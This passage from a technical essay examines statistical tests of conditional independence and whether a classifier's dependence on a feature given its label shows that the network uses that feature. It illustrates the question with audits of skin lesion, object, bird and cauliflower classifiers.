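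Dividing by the standard deviation of the products matters here for the same reason as with classes of unequal variance. In an example by Shah and Peters, L is standard normal, and R and B each equal L times their own independent standard normal noise. Even with perfect regressions, Fisher's z test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly reject about 26 per cent of the time in large samples, whereas Z would reject about 5 per cent of the time. In their simulations with similar data, applying HSIC to the residuals also rejected too often.

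Shah and Peters recommend fitting the regressions on the same cases that the test uses. Fitting them on separate cases makes it easier to prove results about power, but predictions for new cases usually have larger errors, so the type I error tends to be worse. This advice applies only to the regressions on L, not to a search for f and g.

For a representation with many units, one calculates Z for every pair of a unit and a component of B, and takes the largest absolute value. One sets the threshold by simulating normal variables with the same correlations as the residual products. Shah and Peters prefer the maximum to a sum of squares because a sum also accumulates the small regression errors of all the units. Under stricter conditions on the errors, the method works even with more units than cases.

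They also show that no sample size is large enough to make the test reliable for every curve. They set R and B equal to $e^{-L^2/2}\sin(aL)$ plus independent noise, where a larger $a$ makes the curve oscillate faster. For each sample size of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found a value of $a$ at which the test with boosted trees rejected too often. This curve is far less contrived than information in the thirtieth decimal, although few relations with age are likely to oscillate so fast.

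### Dependence the generalised covariance measure misses

The test estimates the covariance of R and B at fixed L, averaged over L. Like partial correlation with a one-hot label, it can miss nonlinear dependence and covariances that change sign with L. In an example from *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, the noise in R and the noise in B have correlation sin(βL), where β sets how fast the correlation changes sign. This correlation averages to zero when L is standard normal, so the test has no useful power even when the dependence is strong at particular values of L.

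A weighted version can detect such changes of sign. It multiplies each product of residuals by a function of L, for example the expected sign of the covariance (+1 or −1), which can be learned on separate cases. Detecting nonlinear dependence requires transforming R and B. Shah and Peters suggest computing many transformations, chosen without looking at the data, and applying the maximum test to all of them. *A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) instead combines the measure with kernels. In experiments on two simulated datasets, the resulting test performed better than the original measure and the weighted version.

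Searching for the maximal partial correlation is harder when L is continuous than when it is a class label. Each candidate pair f and g requires new estimates of the means of f(R) and g(B) given L, because knowing the mean of R given L is little help in estimating the mean of R². The search also tends to select functions whose means the regression fits badly, as it does when classes are coded as numbers.

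### Binning the covariate

A simpler approach is to divide L into bins, treat each bin as a class and shuffle B within bins. This gives an exact test of conditional independence given the bin. But R and B may still depend on where L falls inside the bin, as with rounded soft labels. The next table shows the partial correlation that remains in the example with squares when all bins are equally likely.

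| Number of bins | Partial correlation given the bin |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.07 |

Splitting L at zero removes none of the covariance because L² has the same distribution on both sides. With 20 bins, about 96 per cent of the remaining covariance comes from the two outermost bins, where L² varies most. A test with 1,000 cases and 20 bins would still reject almost every time. With 100 bins of ten cases each, it would reject much less often, but far more than 5 per cent of the time.

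Binning causes smaller errors when the means of R and B change more slowly with L. If L is spread evenly over a bin of width h, and both means are linear in L with slopes $s_R$ and $s_B$, the covariance left inside the bin is $s_R s_B h^2/12$. Suppose L is the age of patients between 20 and 80, and both means rise by one standard deviation of the noise every 20 years. Ten-year bins then leave a partial correlation of 0.02. A permutation test at the 5 per cent level rejects about 10 per cent of the time with 1,000 patients, 53 per cent with 10,000 and almost always with 100,000. With two-year bins, the rate for 10,000 patients is 5.1 per cent. The bins therefore have to become narrower as the sample grows.

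In their 2022 paper on local permutation tests, Kim and colleagues justify binning by assuming that the conditional distributions change smoothly with L. Fröhlich and colleagues tested a method that shuffles values among cases with similar L. It kept its level on a smooth benchmark, but its type I error control broke down completely when the smoothness assumption failed because R and B were functions that oscillate faster and faster near zero. L had 100 dimensions in that experiment, with only 500 to 1,500 cases, so even the nearest cases were far apart.

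### False positives in kernel tests

Kernel tests can detect the nonlinear and sign-changing dependence that the generalised covariance measure misses. They compare many functions of R and B, and each function's mean given L has to be estimated accurately. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* shows that estimating these means is the only obstacle in principle. If we knew all of them, a kernel test could keep its level at every sample size and detect any fixed dependence in a large enough sample.

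The original justification of the kernel test is incomplete when the means are estimated. Zhang and colleagues derived the reference distribution for the true means and sketched a proof that it also holds for ridge regression estimates. Sutherland reports that the sketch is incorrect and that one of its authors has acknowledged the gap.

Regression errors create false positives because they vary smoothly with L. If the regression for R overestimates it for one patient aged 70, it probably does so for others of about that age, and the same is true for B. The kernel statistic compares pairs of cases with similar L, so these shared errors look like dependence between R and B given L. If the regressions stay fixed while the number of test cases, n, grows, the expected statistic stays above zero while the rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The type I error rate then approaches 100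 per cent. Fitting the regressions on separate data does not prevent this.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* measured the effect with three covariates, using 200 cases for the regressions and 200 for the test. It chose the kernel on L to maximise power. The nominal level was 5 per cent, and each rate comes from 100 runs.

| What R and B depend on | Type I error | Type II error |
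|---|---|---|
| The same covariate | 21 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Different covariates | 10 per cent | 8 per cent |

When R and B depend on the same covariate, their regression errors tend to be correlated, which doubles the false positives. These correlated errors also make real dependence look stronger, so the type II error of zero doesn't mean the test is better. In a simpler problem with one covariate, using 1,000 cases for the regressions instead of 200 controlled the type I error.

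Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, reduce these errors with SplitKCI. The usual statistic multiplies the residual of R in one case by the residual of R in another. SplitKCI calculates these two residuals from separate regressions, each fitted on half of the data, so the regressions' random errors are unrelated and no longer add up. Each regression is less accurate, but Pogodin and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound on the total bias. When extra pairs of B and L are available, they also use them to fit the regression of B. In an audit, extra pairs of R and L are often easier to get, by running the network on images with a known L but no record of B. Conditional independence is symmetric, so one can swap the roles of R and B to use these pairs.

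In one of their simulations, R contained the square of the noise in B. SplitKCI made fewer false rejections than the ordinary kernel test, but it reached the 5 per cent level only when both regressions had more data. The generalised covariance measure kept its level but almost never detected the dependence. But with 40 covariates and a quadratic relation, none of the methods reached the nominal level, and the kernel tests did much better than the generalised covariance measure. In one of the high-dimensional simulations by Fröhlich and colleagues, the generalised covariance measure kept its level but had very low power.

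We usually don't know whether conditional independence holds in real data, but we can alter the data so that it does. Pogodin and colleagues did this with car insurance prices in four US states, to test whether prices depend on living in a minority neighbourhood once the driver's risk is fixed. They divided risk into 20 clusters and shuffled the prices within each cluster, separately for each company and state. The ordinary kernel test and SplitKCI both rejected about 5 per cent of the time on the shuffled data. On the real data, both tests and the generalised covariance measure rejected conditional independence in all four states. The results on the shuffled data are reassuring, but those data are an easier case than the real data because shuffling removes any trend of price with risk within a cluster.

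An auditor can make a harder check by fitting smooth curves for R and B given L, shuffling the residuals separately for each variable, adding them back to the curves, and running the whole test on the result, with new regressions. If the spread of the residuals changes with L, the auditor should shuffle them only among cases with similar L. A rejection rate well above 5 per cent shows that the regressions are not accurate enough for this sample size. A rate near 5 per cent is weaker evidence that they are accurate enough, since the true curves may be less smooth than the fitted ones.

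### Testing the conditional mean with generative networks

When L is itself an image, binning is hopeless and simple kernels work poorly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, use neural networks for the adjustment and test a weaker hypothesis:

$$E(B\mid R,L) = E(B\mid L).$$

In one example, B is a person's age, L is a photograph of the face with one region blacked out, and R is the hidden region. Under the hypothesis, seeing the hidden region would not improve the best prediction of age, as measured by squared error. This is mean independence with L held fixed, so the region could still affect the prediction's uncertainty, unless B has only two values.

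One network learns to predict B from L, and its prediction error is the residual of B. A second network generates plausible versions of R from L and random noise. The average of the kernel features over many generated versions estimates their mean given L, and subtracting this average from the kernel features of the real R gives the residual of R. For each pair of cases, the test multiplies together the two residuals of B, the similarity of the two residuals of R, and a kernel on L. The statistic is the average of these products. It can therefore detect nonlinear effects of R and effects that change sign with L. The p-value comes from a bootstrap.

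As with the generalised covariance measure, the type I error depends on the product of the two networks' errors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove that it approaches the nominal level if this product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. They also prove that the test can detect effects as small as order $1/\sqrt n$, while several earlier tests need effects of order $n^{-1/4}$. With 100 times as much data, the smallest detectable effect falls by a factor of 10 for this test and about 3 for the earlier ones.

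*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* notes that this is in effect a kernel test with a linear kernel on B, and repeats the experiment on faces. When the network that predicted age was pretrained on ImageNet, the p-values for the masked regions stayed above 5 per cent, which suggested that no single region was essential for predicting age. When the same network was trained from random weights, its predictions were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region. The photographs and the hypothesis were the same, so the difference came from the quality of the regression. A p-value from such a test is hard to interpret without the prediction error of the networks used to compute it.

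## Does dependence given the label show that a network uses a feature?

Suppose a well-calibrated test finds that a classifier's output depends on fur colour once the label is fixed. In their paper on the box and the cross, Reimers and colleagues conclude from such a result that the network uses fur colour, meaning that the function it computes takes fur colour as an input. They derive this inference from a causal model of how people train and test networks.

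### The causal argument

A structural causal model gives each variable as a function of other variables and independent noise. Drawing an arrow from each input of a function to its output turns the model into a graph. For supervised learning, the graph has these arrows:

$$L \to \text{training set} \to W \to R, \qquad L \to B, \qquad L \to O \to R.$$

W stands for the network's weights, and O for all image features that are independent of B given L. The open question is whether there is also an arrow from B to R.

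Reimers and colleagues answer it with a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, often summarised as "no correlation without causation". The argument has four steps:

1. If R and B are dependent, then B causes R, R causes B, or a third variable causes both.
2. The network computes its output after the image exists, so R does not cause B.
3. In the graph, L is the only variable that causes both, and holding it fixed removes its contribution.
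4. If R and B are still dependent, B must cause R, and the only route from an image's features to R is the classifier.

The logic is valid. Without an arrow from B to R, the output R would depend only on O and the weights W. The weights are fixed after training, and O is defined to be independent of B given L, so R would also be independent of B given L. But the argument assumes that B and O together make up everything in an image that the network could use, and real images also contain other features that vary with B within a class.

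### Features that vary with the tested one

Among dogs, head shape varies with fur colour because both depend on breed. Let H measure head shape and let B be the brightness of the fur. Suppose that within the class, the two are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Then H = 0.6B + 0.8U, where U is independent of B. The graph can't include H, because O may contain only features that are independent of B. A network that reads head shape therefore has to be represented as one that reads B and U, which means that it counts as using colour. But we could also write B = 0.6H + 0.8V, where V is independent of H, and describe a network that reads colour as one that uses head shape. Data on R, B and L can't distinguish between these descriptions, but repainting a dog can, because it changes B without changing H.

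| Output R | Correlation with brightness within the class | Change in R if brightness rises by 1 and head shape stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.60 | 0 |
| H + 0.3B | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| H − 0.3B | 0.35 | −0.3 |
| H − 0.6B | 0 | −0.6 |

A network that outputs H depends on colour given the label, although painting the dog would not change its output. For a network that outputs H − 0.3B, the correlation is positive, yet painting a dog brighter lowers the output. The network that outputs H − 0.6B responds most strongly to paint of the three, but it still passes the test because its output equals 0.8U. It uses colour to cancel the part of head shape that is correlated with colour.

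Reimers and colleagues restrict O because they see no point in asking whether a network that computes a function of x³ uses x or x³. That is sensible when each feature determines the other, which is not true of head shape and colour. In their later study of skin lesions, they list the problem among the method's limits. The length of a lesion's border, for example, also contains information about its area. They therefore test the ratio 4πA/P², where A is the area and P the perimeter. This ratio is 1 for a circle of any size, but it may still be correlated with size in the data. If larger lesions in a collection tend to have more irregular borders, the output of a network that uses only size will still depend on the ratio.

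### A label that is coarser than the signal

Suppose a network reads the extent of an infection, S, from a chest X-ray and outputs it, so its output R equals S. On a standardised scale, S is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label L records only whether S is positive. Let B be the level of an inflammation marker in the patient's blood, equal to S plus independent noise with variance 1. The marker is not in the image, so the network cannot use it.

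Within each class, S still has a variance of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, and this variation appears in both R and B. Their partial correlation is therefore

$$r_{RB\cdot L} = \sqrt{\frac{0.363}{0.363+1}} \approx 0.52,$$

compared with a raw correlation of 0.71. With 200 patients, Fisher's z test would reject conditional independence almost every time. The rejection would be correct, because R and B are dependent given L. The error would lie in concluding that the network uses the marker.

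A finer label reduces the partial correlation only gradually. If L recorded four equally common grades of severity, it would be 0.35, and with ten grades it would be 0.20. Given S itself, R is constant and so independent of B.

The result also depends on the form of the network's output. If the output were only "infected" or "healthy", with the threshold at zero, R would equal L and leave no residual, and the same network would show no dependence on the marker given the label. A classifier's score often reflects how clear or severe a case is, so when the label has only two values, we should expect the score to depend on many other signs of severity too.

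### Other common causes

*Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019) divides Reichenbach's principle into two parts. The qualitative part says that dependence needs a causal explanation. The quantitative part says that two variables, neither of which causes the other, are independent given their *complete* common cause, meaning all their common causes together. Holding the label fixed is therefore enough only if there is no other common cause. In *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, an earlier version of the argument, Reimers, Runge and Denzler state that they assume there is none and leave removing this assumption to future work.

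The hospital that took an image can affect both the network's output and whether the image contains a ruler. Suppose that, for each diagnosis, half the images come from each of two hospitals. One hospital's camera has a tint that raises the network's output by one standard deviation, measured among images with the same diagnosis and hospital. Rulers appear in 80 per cent of that hospital's images and in 20 per cent of the other's. If the network ignores rulers, the partial correlation between output and ruler is still 0.27 given the diagnosis, but zero given both the diagnosis and the hospital.

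Penzel and colleagues tested two skin lesion classifiers, and the results indicated that both used an image's identification number in the archive. The networks receive only pixels, not this number. Penzel and colleagues explain that the archive numbers images consecutively, so the number indicates which collection an image came from. Collections differ in ways that a network can detect from the pixels.

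### Arrows in the opposite direction

The graph also assumes that the label influences the features. This is reasonable for the labels "cat" and "dog", because an animal's species affects its appearance. But in some cases the features determine the label. Dermatologists who apply the ABCD rule score a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures, combine the scores, and compare the total with a threshold. If a dataset took its labels from this rule, each of the four features would influence the label.

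Holding such a label fixed can create dependence between a network's output and a feature it doesn't use. Suppose asymmetry and large size each occur in half of all lesions, independently of each other, and annotators label a lesion "suspicious" if it has at least one of them. A network detects only asymmetry. Among suspicious lesions, those without asymmetry must be large, so the network's output has a correlation of −0.5 with size. Among the other lesions neither feature varies, so the partial correlation given the label is also −0.5. The correlation without conditioning on the label is zero, which in this case correctly reflects that the network doesn't use size.

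*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) traces the principle to the idea that no effect precedes its cause. A prediction therefore can't change the colour of a dog that someone has already photographed. The second step of the argument fails, though, if B comes from records made after a doctor saw the prediction, because the prediction can change whether the doctor orders a biopsy.

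### Use without dependence

To conclude from independence that a network does *not* use a feature, we must also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies they are. In their early paper, Reimers and colleagues warn that simple cases violate this assumption, including effects that cancel out and functions that depend only on whether two inputs differ.

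Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of the fur and the background is bright, and half of the backgrounds are bright regardless of the animal's colour and species. Its output is then independent of fur colour in both classes, yet switching any animal's fur between bright and dark would change the output. Reimers and colleagues note in the skin lesion study that the test cannot detect an effect that changes individual outputs but leaves their distribution the same. No test statistic can detect such an effect from data that contain only R, B and L. Testing fur and background together as one variable would reveal the dependence.

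The test also can't show whether a network uses a feature when the network's predictions are perfect, because they leave no residual. The early paper includes an "oracle" that outputs the true value without using the input. The test correctly indicates that the oracle uses neither of two candidate features, but it would give the same result for a network that computed the true value from them.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

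These examples suggest controlling for variables that influence both B and what the network reads, such as the hospital or the severity of the disease. Each variable added to the class changes the question, however. Conditioning on the diagnosis tests whether the output varies with rulers among patients with the same diagnosis. Adding the hospital tests whether the output varies with rulers among patients with the same diagnosis at the same hospital.

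Controlling for a consequence of both R and B is a mistake. Suppose a network's risk score and the patient's age are independent, each with variance 1, and a doctor's urgency rating equals their sum plus independent noise with variance 2. The score and age each correlate 0.5 with the rating, so their partial correlation given the rating is (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about −0.33. Among patients with the same rating, those with lower scores tend to be older. An auditor who uses past decisions as labels can run into this problem whenever the network influenced those decisions. It also arises without controlling for the rating if the dataset contains only patients the doctor rated as urgent.

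Controlling for a noisy version of a common cause removes only part of its effect. The output of the first classifier of cats and dogs was independent of colour given the species. If annotators mislabel a random 10 per cent of the animals, the recorded label has a correlation of 0.64 with the output and 0.48 with colour. The correlation between output and colour is still 0.48, so their partial correlation given the recorded label is 0.26. With 2 per cent of the labels wrong, it would still be 0.07. Because a large test set makes such small correlations statistically significant, an auditor should estimate the rate of label errors before interpreting them.

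A test can also control for too much. A network might detect fur colour through the average brightness of the pixels that show the animal. Holding that average fixed would remove most of the variation in colour that the network responds to, so the test could miss that the network uses colour. Determining whether a variable is a common cause, a consequence or a step on the way from B to R requires knowledge of how the data arose, which correlations don't provide.

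### Information present and information used

Penzel and colleagues' conclusion from the test is weaker than that of the original argument. They write that the test can show "any information flow between the feature and the prediction", but not that changing the feature would change the prediction. The word "flow" may still suggest too much, because in the X-ray example the network uses the extent of the infection, which the blood marker also reflects, and nothing flows from the marker to the network.

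Dependence given the label shows that the output contains information about B beyond what the label provides, and this conclusion doesn't require a causal graph. Since a network computes its output from the image, it must respond to something in the image that varies with B within at least one class. This may be B itself, head shape, the camera or the severity of a disease.

Dependence given the label is even weaker evidence that the network uses a feature when it is measured at an inner layer, because later layers may not use all the information in that layer. Testing the final output avoids this problem, but it still doesn't show whether the network uses colour or something correlated with colour.

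For some purposes, only the presence of information matters. If a diagnostic score reveals more about a patient's age than the diagnosis implies, it does so whether the score depends on body hair or on some other sign of age. A fairness rule that requires equal error rates for men and women with the same diagnosis is a conditional independence requirement, so one can check it without a causal argument. Whether the network uses the feature itself matters when predicting the effect of a change, such as a clinic no longer placing rulers next to lesions.

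### Changing the feature instead

An auditor can run a network on any image, including an edited one. If an edit changes B and nothing else relevant, comparing the outputs before and after it answers the causal question directly. *Facing Asymmetry* (Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, 2024) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which separates questions about associations, about interventions and about what would have happened in a particular case. The paper places the test of Reimers and colleagues at the level of associations. Moving from associations to interventions requires either new data or causal assumptions, and the graph with its restriction on O supplied those assumptions.

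Büchner and colleagues rendered artificial faces and varied only their symmetry, keeping identity, lighting and pose fixed. All 17 facial expression classifiers responded to the change. Rendered faces differ from photographs, so the size of the effect may be different for real patients.

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use an image-generating model to edit photographs according to text instructions, for example to make an animal's fur black. They increase the strength of the edit step by step, record the network's output, and average the absolute value of its slope. Taking absolute values prevents rises and falls from cancelling. An age classifier might give a higher age as hair turns grey and a lower one as it becomes platinum blond.

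They compared three classifiers of cats and dogs. One learned from photographs with mixed fur colours, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. The supplement to their paper also reports conditional independence tests for the same networks. The next table shows the majority result of three tests at the 5 per cent level and the average change in output per editing step. They edited the fur colour of all dark cats in the test set, and the background for ten light dogs and ten dark cats.

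| Training photographs | Fur: dependence given the label | Fur: change per step | Background: dependence given the label | Background: change per step, dogs | Background: change per step, cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colours | Yes | 0.0015 | No | 0.0029 | 0.0008 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | Yes | 0.0047 | Yes | 0.0002 | Below 0.0001 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | Yes | 0.0031 | Yes | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |

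Both approaches show that all three networks respond to fur colour, but the edits also show that the two networks with biased training respond two to three times as strongly as the third. On average, lightening the dark cats changed the predicted species only for those two networks.

The results for the background conflict. The tests found dependence for the network trained on dark cats and light dogs, yet this network responded least to the edits. One possible explanation is that a photograph's exposure affects both fur and background, so a network that relies on fur colour would depend on background brightness without using it. Another is that the edited animals matched this network's training photographs, so its predicted probabilities were probably close to 0 or 1, where they can hardly change. Ten images per species are too few to tell which explanation is right.

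It is hard to edit one feature of an image without changing others. When Penzel and Denzler asked the image model to alter only the background, it sometimes altered the animal instead, so they darkened or brightened the edges of the images using hand-designed rules. Some features are even harder to isolate. Reimers and colleagues point out that making a skin lesion less symmetric would also change its area, border and colour, and that there are infinitely many ways to do it. Their test needs no edited images, which is its main advantage for such features.

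One also has to decide what else should change with B. Repainting a dog changes its brightness but not its head shape, whereas choosing a naturally brighter dog tends to change both. For the network that outputs H, one unit of brightness changes the output by 0 in the first case and by 0.6 on average in the second. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) measures how much such links between features matter in a search for the smallest sets of features whose change would alter a prediction. In simulated systems, a search that ignored the links found 59 per cent more sets but only a third of the correct ones. Three quarters of the sets it found altered the prediction but were larger than necessary, because changing fewer features would have changed others too.

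The coloured patches in skin lesion images are easier to handle, because they can be pasted into an image without altering the lesion. When Penzel and Denzler pasted them into images of melanoma, the average prediction changed from melanoma to benign for a network trained on data in which half of the benign images had patches. The predictions of a network trained without patches barely changed. Some other peculiarity of the collection that contains the patches could explain a dependence on patches given the diagnosis, but it could not explain this change in prediction.

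## What the tests found in trained networks

Auditors can check a test against the right answer only when the network is very small. The network that classifies boxes and crosses was small enough for Reimers and colleagues to look up which of the seven patterns its filter detects. At the 5 per cent level, partial correlation given the class flagged only that pattern, whereas ordinary correlation would have flagged all seven. The p-values of the other six under partial correlation lay between 0.38 and 0.98.

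This example is easy because the patterns vary largely separately, which features of real photographs seldom do. The patterns vary this way because images of the same class differ only in random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel.

### Everyday objects and birds

In the same paper, Reimers and colleagues tested two networks, ML-GCN and SRN, that recognise 80 kinds of object in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each kind, they used RCoT at the 0.1 per cent significance level to test whether the network's score depends on the object's size or position once the label is known. The table shows for how many kinds the test found a dependence.

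| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

If the tests are calibrated, 80 of them at this level produce 0.08 false positives on average, so chance doesn't explain these counts. ML-GCN was trained on randomly mirrored images, which is consistent with the single detection for the left or right half. Horizontal position still mattered for ten kinds of object, possibly because mirroring doesn't change an object's distance from the centre and photographs often cut off objects near the edge.

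Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN because position affects its scores for fewer kinds of object. But the counts don't measure how strong the dependence is, and position is related to other properties. For example, objects low in a photograph tend to be closer to the camera. Area had no detectable effect on ML-GCN's scores for seven kinds, including toasters and hairdryers, which they suggest the network may recognise from context. But toasters and hairdryers each appear in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267, so low statistical power would explain the result equally well.

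Low statistical power is a bigger problem in their experiment with birds. Yellow patches near the eyes and white throat markings distinguish white-throated from white-crowned sparrows. RCoT detected no dependence of a classifier's output on the area or colour of either marking, with p-values from 0.33 to 0.45, and the authors conclude that these features are not relevant to the classifier. But they had only 120 images. If about half show the markings, even a simple correlation test on that half, at the 5 per cent level, would detect a correlation of 0.2 only a third of the time.

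### Skin lesion classifiers

In the largest of these audits, the 2021 study of skin lesions, Reimers and colleagues tested 23 outputs against twelve features. Nine outputs are scores for how likely a lesion is to be a melanoma, and six are scores for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth. These 15 come from three network architectures, with different ways of combining the scores for altered copies of each image. The other eight are the class scores of an ensemble of five networks. The melanoma networks had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, according to the study's supplement. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

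Most tests used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images. Each output-feature pair went through three tests at the 1 per cent level: partial correlation, HSIC on the residuals of 1,000 random images, and FCIT, which checks whether a decision tree can use one variable to predict the other. A feature counted as used if at least two tests found that the output depended on it.

To validate the method, they included four features that should carry little or no useful information: the lesion's orientation in the image, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a handwritten-digit network assigns to the lesion's outline. These make 92 pairs. The authors report majority detections for two of them, both involving the image number and the ensemble, but their results table contains a third, for random symmetry and the ensemble's score for vascular lesions.

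The individual tests did less well than the vote. Partial correlation flagged one pair, FCIT four and HSIC twelve. If all 92 pairs were unrelated, a calibrated test would flag about one. Some of HSIC's twelve may be correct, because the image number indicates which collection an image came from, and random symmetry describes the lesion's shape, since a round lesion is symmetric about any axis. Orientation is the cleanest control, and no test flagged it for any output.

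The next table gives the majority results for the other eight features.

| Feature | Melanoma networks (9) | Keratosis networks (6) | Ensemble (8) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
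| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

(For dermoscopic structures, the paper's text gives one more detection among the melanoma networks and one more among the keratosis networks than its results table does.)

The first four features belong to the ABCD rule, which dermatologists designed to recognise melanoma, so it makes sense that asymmetry and border matter for the melanoma networks and not for the keratosis networks. But the nine melanoma outputs share three architectures and the same test images, so "9 of 9" is much weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be.

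The 2020 paper had found the reverse. RCoT flagged symmetry for a classifier's keratosis score (p = 0.022) but not for its melanoma score (p = 0.632). That experiment used one test at the 5 per cent level on the validation images of a 2017 competition. The later result deserves more weight because all three tests agreed for all nine melanoma outputs on a large collection.

The low count for colour probably reflects how colour was measured. The measure was the number of colours, out of six, that occur in the lesion, and a single pixel was enough for a colour to count. The 2021 paper suggests that networks may favour shape over colour. But *Understanding Deep Learning*, Reimers's 2023 doctoral thesis, reports that many of the classifiers use colour when the measure includes saturation and brightness.

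Skin colour has a similar problem, because the feature summarises a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, and these pixels also vary with the lighting and the camera. The choice of label matters for age, because patients with different benign lesions differ in typical age. Holding only "melanoma or not" fixed would therefore leave a link between age and any score that distinguishes among benign lesions. The result for coloured patches is the most secure, because the experiment described earlier showed that pasting patches into melanoma images changed the predictions of a network trained on images with patches.

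### Four detections or twenty

The test results differed most for dermoscopic structures, a feature that counts how many of five kinds of structure, such as pigment networks and globules, appear in a lesion. The dataset had 2,594 images with the necessary annotations. Partial correlation flagged four of the 23 outputs, HSIC flagged 20, and FCIT flagged none.

Reimers and colleagues infer that the structures make a lesion harder to classify without counting for or against any diagnosis. The number of structures would then affect the spread of the scores but not their average. Unlike partial correlation, HSIC can detect such a change.

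Unequal variances in the classes could also produce this pattern, because the authors shuffled the residuals across the whole sample. If melanomas vary more than benign lesions in both their scores and their number of structures, HSIC can reject conditional independence even when it holds, as in the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The scores of melanomas plausibly do vary more, since a good classifier gives most benign lesions a score near zero.

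The authors chose a very wide kernel, which makes HSIC less sensitive to differences in spread. That weakens both explanations, and neither clearly accounts for all 20 detections. Repeating the HSIC test while shuffling only within each diagnosis would show how many of the detections remain. In his thesis, Reimers concludes that no network uses the structures. He notes that they are hard to find, since the best entry in a competition to outline them reached an overlap score of only 0.307 out of 1.

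### Feature use during training

Penzel and colleagues applied the method repeatedly during network training. They dropped partial correlation and FCIT, although both had behaved similarly in their trials, because they considered them less powerful and not strictly tests of conditional independence. They instead used the majority vote described earlier, among HSIC, RCoT and a test based on mutual information. This version of HSIC shuffles within labels, so unequal variances no longer cause false positives.

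The simplest task has 100 inputs, each a random number between 0 and 1. The network must recognise the half of the examples in which the first or last input has its sign reversed, so only those two inputs matter. Before training, tests on 1,000 examples found dependence on 26 inputs. The number fell to three when the network became as accurate as a linear classifier (87 per cent), and to two after 45 rounds of training.

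The initial 26 may reflect real effects, because a network with random weights responds at least slightly to nearly every input. Similarly, the final count of two means only that any effect of the other 98 is too small to detect with 1,000 examples.

In the second task, a network learned to distinguish handwritten threes from eights. The 20 tested features were an image's distances from the average image of each digit and of ten kinds of clothing. HSIC and RCoT found that the network came to depend on fewer of them, mainly the distances from three, eight and, unexpectedly, six. The test based on mutual information flagged nearly all 20 throughout. Penzel and colleagues treat this as a failure of the test. It may be, but widespread dependence would not be surprising, because all 20 distances come from the same pixels and a change in the shape of a three alters many of them at once.

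The third task was to separate melanomas from benign moles in more than 33,000 images, using the twelve features of the 2021 study. The authors tested the network after every batch of training images, for about 1,000 batches. At the start, a network with weights learned on ImageNet already depended on a quarter of the features, while one with random weights depended on none. After about 200 batches, both depended on roughly 60 per cent. Running three tests for each of the twelve features after every batch makes about 36,000 tests per network. Even calibrated tests could produce hundreds of false positives among that many, so a detection in an isolated batch is weak evidence that the network depends on a feature.

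Towards the end of training, both networks depended on age, sex, skin colour and coloured patches. Both also relied heavily on the number of colours, unlike most classifiers in the 2021 study. The pre-trained network relied more on the border, while the network with random starting weights relied more on dermoscopic structures. Penzel and colleagues conclude that pre-training seems to prevent a network from learning to use these structures. A second network with random starting weights gave very similar results to the first, but the comparison includes only one pre-trained network.

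### Cauliflowers

Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) applied the same three tests in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*. One network predicts from drone images whether a cauliflower will be ready for harvest within three days, and is right 72 per cent of the time. An adjusted version, which reverses predictions that look unreliable, reaches 88 per cent. As a control, they included a network trained only on ImageNet. They tested eight features on 194 images at the 1 per cent significance level.

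The original model's score depended on the recording date, the image's average brightness and the diameter of the cauliflower's head. The adjusted model's score depended on brightness and head diameter, and the control's score depended on none of the features. No model showed dependence on the plant's position in the field, its overall diameter or the amount of weeds. With 194 images, though, even a linear test would detect a correlation of 0.2 only about 59 per cent of the time.

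Farmers use head diameter to decide when to harvest, so the authors take its detection as a sign that the models learned the right feature. But leaves can cover the head completely, and the network must then be responding to something visible that varies with head size, such as the plant's general maturity. Maturity could also explain the dependence on date, because among plants with the same label, those photographed later are probably more mature. The authors instead treat the date as a bias that the adjustment reduces. Their plots show a weaker trend for the adjusted model, but a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two models differ.

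### Conditional probing of language models

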